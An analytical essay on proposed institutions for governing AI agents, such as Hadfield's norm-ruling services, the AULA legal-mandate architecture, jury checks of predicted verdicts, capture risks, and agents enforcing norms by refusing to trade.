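The versions for AI agents are mostly still proposals. Today's certificate authorities don't check how an agent behaves, and if they did, they would also need a way to confirm that the agent now running is the one that passed the check. Hadfield has called for an "Agent ID" that would make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems, according to AI Frontiers' *Gillian Hadfield*. Companies can already buy software that lists their agents and gives each one credentials for a single task, but no national digital identity scheme yet verifies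 AI agents.

Enforcing rules on software agents as they run is much older. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces two decades of research on "electronic institutions". Designers specified the roles and rules in a program called ISLANDER, and another program, AMELI, enforced them and penalized violations. An MSI would also cover norms too open-ended to specify this way, and would add a public procedure for revising them.

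### Public-input exercises and machine-readable law

AI developers already ask the public what their models should do. Hadfield and colleagues object that the developers choose the participants. A developer can also decide which questions to ask and whether to use the answers. The answers go into training, so they don't give an agent an institution to consult when a new kind of case comes up. Still, such exercises have taken place, and Moral Graph Elicitation showed that a panel with no official standing can produce results that most participants consider fair, while nobody has comparable evidence for an MSI.

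*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) based on contracts and legislation. AULA would register every agent and link it to a legally responsible person or company, which signs a mandate for the agent. The mandate combines ordinary legal wording with clauses that software can execute. It can also include a "legal context clause" that refers to the applicable statutes and court decisions, normally in the version in force. Before each action, a program outside the AI model compares the action with these texts, then allows it, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record.

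Suppose the retailer's mandate lets the agent replace suppliers only because of price, quality or reliability. Dropping one over an election falls outside the mandate, so under AULA the program escalates the question to a manager at the retailer, whereas an MSI would supply the association's answer. Escalation makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't help a manager who is also unsure what the community expects.

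AULA works best where somebody has turned the law into code. In 2018, New Zealand and Denmark began programmes to make this easier, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and covers matters like tax and benefit eligibility. For vaguer standards, such as whether a labour practice is unfair, AULA relies on a human reviewer or a designated AI model. Using a model brings back the problem of inconsistent interpretation.

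AULA is being tested in simulations, but Blycha and colleagues haven't yet published the results. They also invite governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions, so they have an interest in AULA's success. The closest evidence they cite is a test of about 12,600 answers to questions about public services in two Australian states. Software that controlled which sources a model could use, and made it cite them, improved the answers of all four models tested. But the researchers who ran the test recommended the software only for single answers to questions, and specifically excluded agents.

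### Whether a prediction can stand in for a jury

A busy service couldn't put every hard question to a real jury, so much depends on how well models can predict a jury's verdict. Models have closely tracked people's average ratings of simple rule violations but have often failed to predict individual verdicts about fairness. Edelman and colleagues hope that richer models of people's values will let AI systems quickly extend those values to new situations. They worry that a powerful company's AI could otherwise get permits for a project that displaces many people before those people have time to respond.

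Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how often to check the predictions. Suppose the MSI sends 200 randomly chosen queries a month to real juries, without showing them its predictions, and the juries disagree with 10 of those predictions. The estimated disagreement rate is then 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. A sample of 200 gives the same precision whether the service answered 100,000 queries that month or 10 million, so the share of queries that juries need to check to estimate the overall rate falls as the service grows.

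Rare topics take more work to check. If one query in 1,000 concerns political pressure, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including one or more (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The MSI would need a separate sample for each topic it wanted to check. If 12 jurors each spend 15 minutes on a case, 200 cases take 600 hours. Doing this for 20 topics would take 12,000 hours a month, probably more than a trade association could manage.

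Some of the disagreements would come from the juries, because two juries can differ about a close case. Giving the same few cases to two juries would show how often this happens. The MSI would also have to send juries some queries that the service answered with high confidence, because otherwise it would never discover mistakes in those answers.

The right interval between checks depends on how fast the norm is changing and how many people a wrong answer affects. With monthly checks, a sudden change in a norm would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, even if the next check always caught it. A new statute or court ruling should therefore trigger an immediate check.

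Even an accurate prediction isn't a jury's decision. The association's members could agree to be bound by predictions, but a supplier outside the association hasn't agreed to that. The prediction is also made before the supplier has had a chance to argue its case, so it can't respond to the supplier's arguments as a jury could.

### When two bodies disagree

Suppose a supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that one community might want agents to avoid such a supplier, while another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. If the city's MSI takes the first view and the retailers' MSI takes the second, the retailer's agent gets conflicting rulings.

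Conflicting answers also weaken enforcement. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a boycott by one buyer doesn't deter the seller, so if the two buyers follow different MSIs and only one MSI condemns skimping, the seller gains by skimping. This is why Hadfield and colleagues say that a group must have only one classification scheme.

Societies with many such bodies handle this with rules about who decides what. In the United States, for example, the constitution lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but doesn't let it abuse children. Under similar rules for MSIs, the city's answer would prevail wherever the city has authority, and a court would decide whether it does. This works less well between countries, which may not share a court.

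Under AULA, the two companies would name in their contract the system that decides disputed events. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between systems in different countries raises an unresolved question of neutrality. The contract also doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it, such as the people the salesperson insulted.

An agent could instead watch which body other agents obey. *Normative Modules* tested this in a fruit-harvesting game where an institution announced a norm that other agents might or might not follow. Agents with a special module for norms were better at noticing when others didn't follow the announced norm, and at then ignoring the institution. This skill would help an agent avoid punishment, but the body that everyone obeys may have no right to decide.

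### Who could capture the service

A developer could gain that kind of influence without choosing any of an MSI's members. If it made one service the default in millions of agents, other agents would have good reason to follow the same service. It could also influence an independent MSI by supplying the staff who turn the assembly's document into examples and a reward model. The assembly can't check a reward model by reading it, so it should hold back some cases that its jurors have labelled and use them to test the finished model.

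People with the necessary expertise often have ties to developers. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, is also a visiting researcher at Google, according to AI Frontiers. Such ties don't discredit anyone's work, but an MSI would need rules for disclosing them.

A government could also capture an MSI, and the danger grows with the number of agents that consult one public service. Hadfield and colleagues point out that when officials exceed their powers, for example by telling private employers to fire the government's critics, citizens depend heavily on those employers to refuse. Today, an official who wants to punish a supplier has to persuade many separate businesses. If all their agents consulted one public MSI, the official's allies would only have to change its document or its jury. Publishing every change and letting courts review it would help. Letting businesses choose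 between services would also help, but it would bring back the problem of conflicting answers.

### Whether fast rulings would freeze norms

Norms often change because people break them and others decide not to object. If agents asked about every doubtful action and obeyed every refusal, people would have fewer breaches to react to. Jurors might also come to see whatever agents always do as normal, and checking the predictions against those jurors' judgments wouldn't reveal the problem.

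Hadfield and colleagues argue that norms are easier to change when there is an identifiable institution. A legislature can start requiring people to wear seat belts, or businesses to serve customers of all races, and people adjust. This explains well how a new norm takes effect, but not where the pressure for it comes from. Before US law required businesses to serve customers of all races, protesters sat at segregated lunch counters and refused to leave. A service that accurately predicted the verdicts of local juries would probably have classified their protest as wrongful.

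It matters whether an agent can act against a ruling. Hadfield and colleagues want agents to be able to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach meant to contest a norm, and to explain the likely consequences to the person they work for. A retailer that thought a norm unjust could then tell its agent to break it openly. AULA leaves less room for this, because a denial stops the agent from acting. An MSI could publish how its juries split and give each ruling an expiry date, so that people could see which norms were losing support.

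An experiment could test how serious the problem is. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of AI agents under different institutions. Researchers could give a ruling service to only one of two matched populations, change what some members of each consider acceptable, and measure how long each population takes to adopt the new norm.

### Whether agents should punish violators

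Hadfield and colleagues also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. They argue that people behave well partly because their trading partners would otherwise leave. If AI agents replaced those partners and ignored breaches, people would have less reason to follow the norms.

Suppose the retailer owes $2,000 under a court judgment and has 100 trading partners. If 30 of them would refuse to deal with a company that ignored a judgment, and each refusal costs the retailer $100, it would lose $3,000 by not paying. Now suppose agents that ignore such breaches replace 80 of the 100 partners, including 24 of those 30. Only six partners would still refuse, so the retailer would lose $600 and be better off not paying.

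The argument is sound but incomplete, because agents that punish can make mistakes. The models in Wynn and colleagues' experiments couldn't reliably tell an enforced rule from other agents' habits, and an enforcer with that weakness would punish people who had broken no rule. Agents could consult an MSI to learn the rules, but if they all relied on one service, its errors would do more damage. If 100 trading partners each independently condemn 2% of innocent companies by mistake, an innocent company loses two partners on average. If all 100 rely on a single service with the same error rate, one innocent company in 50 loses every partner at once.

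That company might not even find out why. Wynn and colleagues note that people often punish breaches through silence or avoidance, which doesn't show which rule someone broke. A person can ask a neighbour what is wrong, but a small supplier can't easily question thousands of agents that have stopped replying. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should disclose how they treat AI agents and justify any restrictions by concrete or reasonably expected harms. People whom agents refuse to deal with deserve at least the same disclosure and justification.

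Blycha and colleagues take a model for limited punishment from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, who hunt in central Africa's Ituri forest. A hunter named Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The others took back the meat and refused to speak to him for several hours, but that night he joined in the singing and they accepted him again. Critics say Turnbull idealised the BaMbuti, but the features AULA borrows don't depend on whether he did. Under AULA, an agent would report a breach. Once someone had verified it, other agents would restrict their dealings with the offender in proportion to the breach and restore them after it had put things right. Blycha and colleagues list the rate of false or collusive reports among the questions for their simulations.

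An unpaid court judgment against a retailer would be a sensible place to start, because the retailer has already had a hearing. Other suppliers' agents could check with a public service that the judgment was valid and unpaid, then ask the retailer to pay in advance until it settled the debt. If the only evidence that a company hasn't paid its taxes is that a crowd on social media says so, agents should keep trading with it unless a court or the tax authority confirms the accusation.
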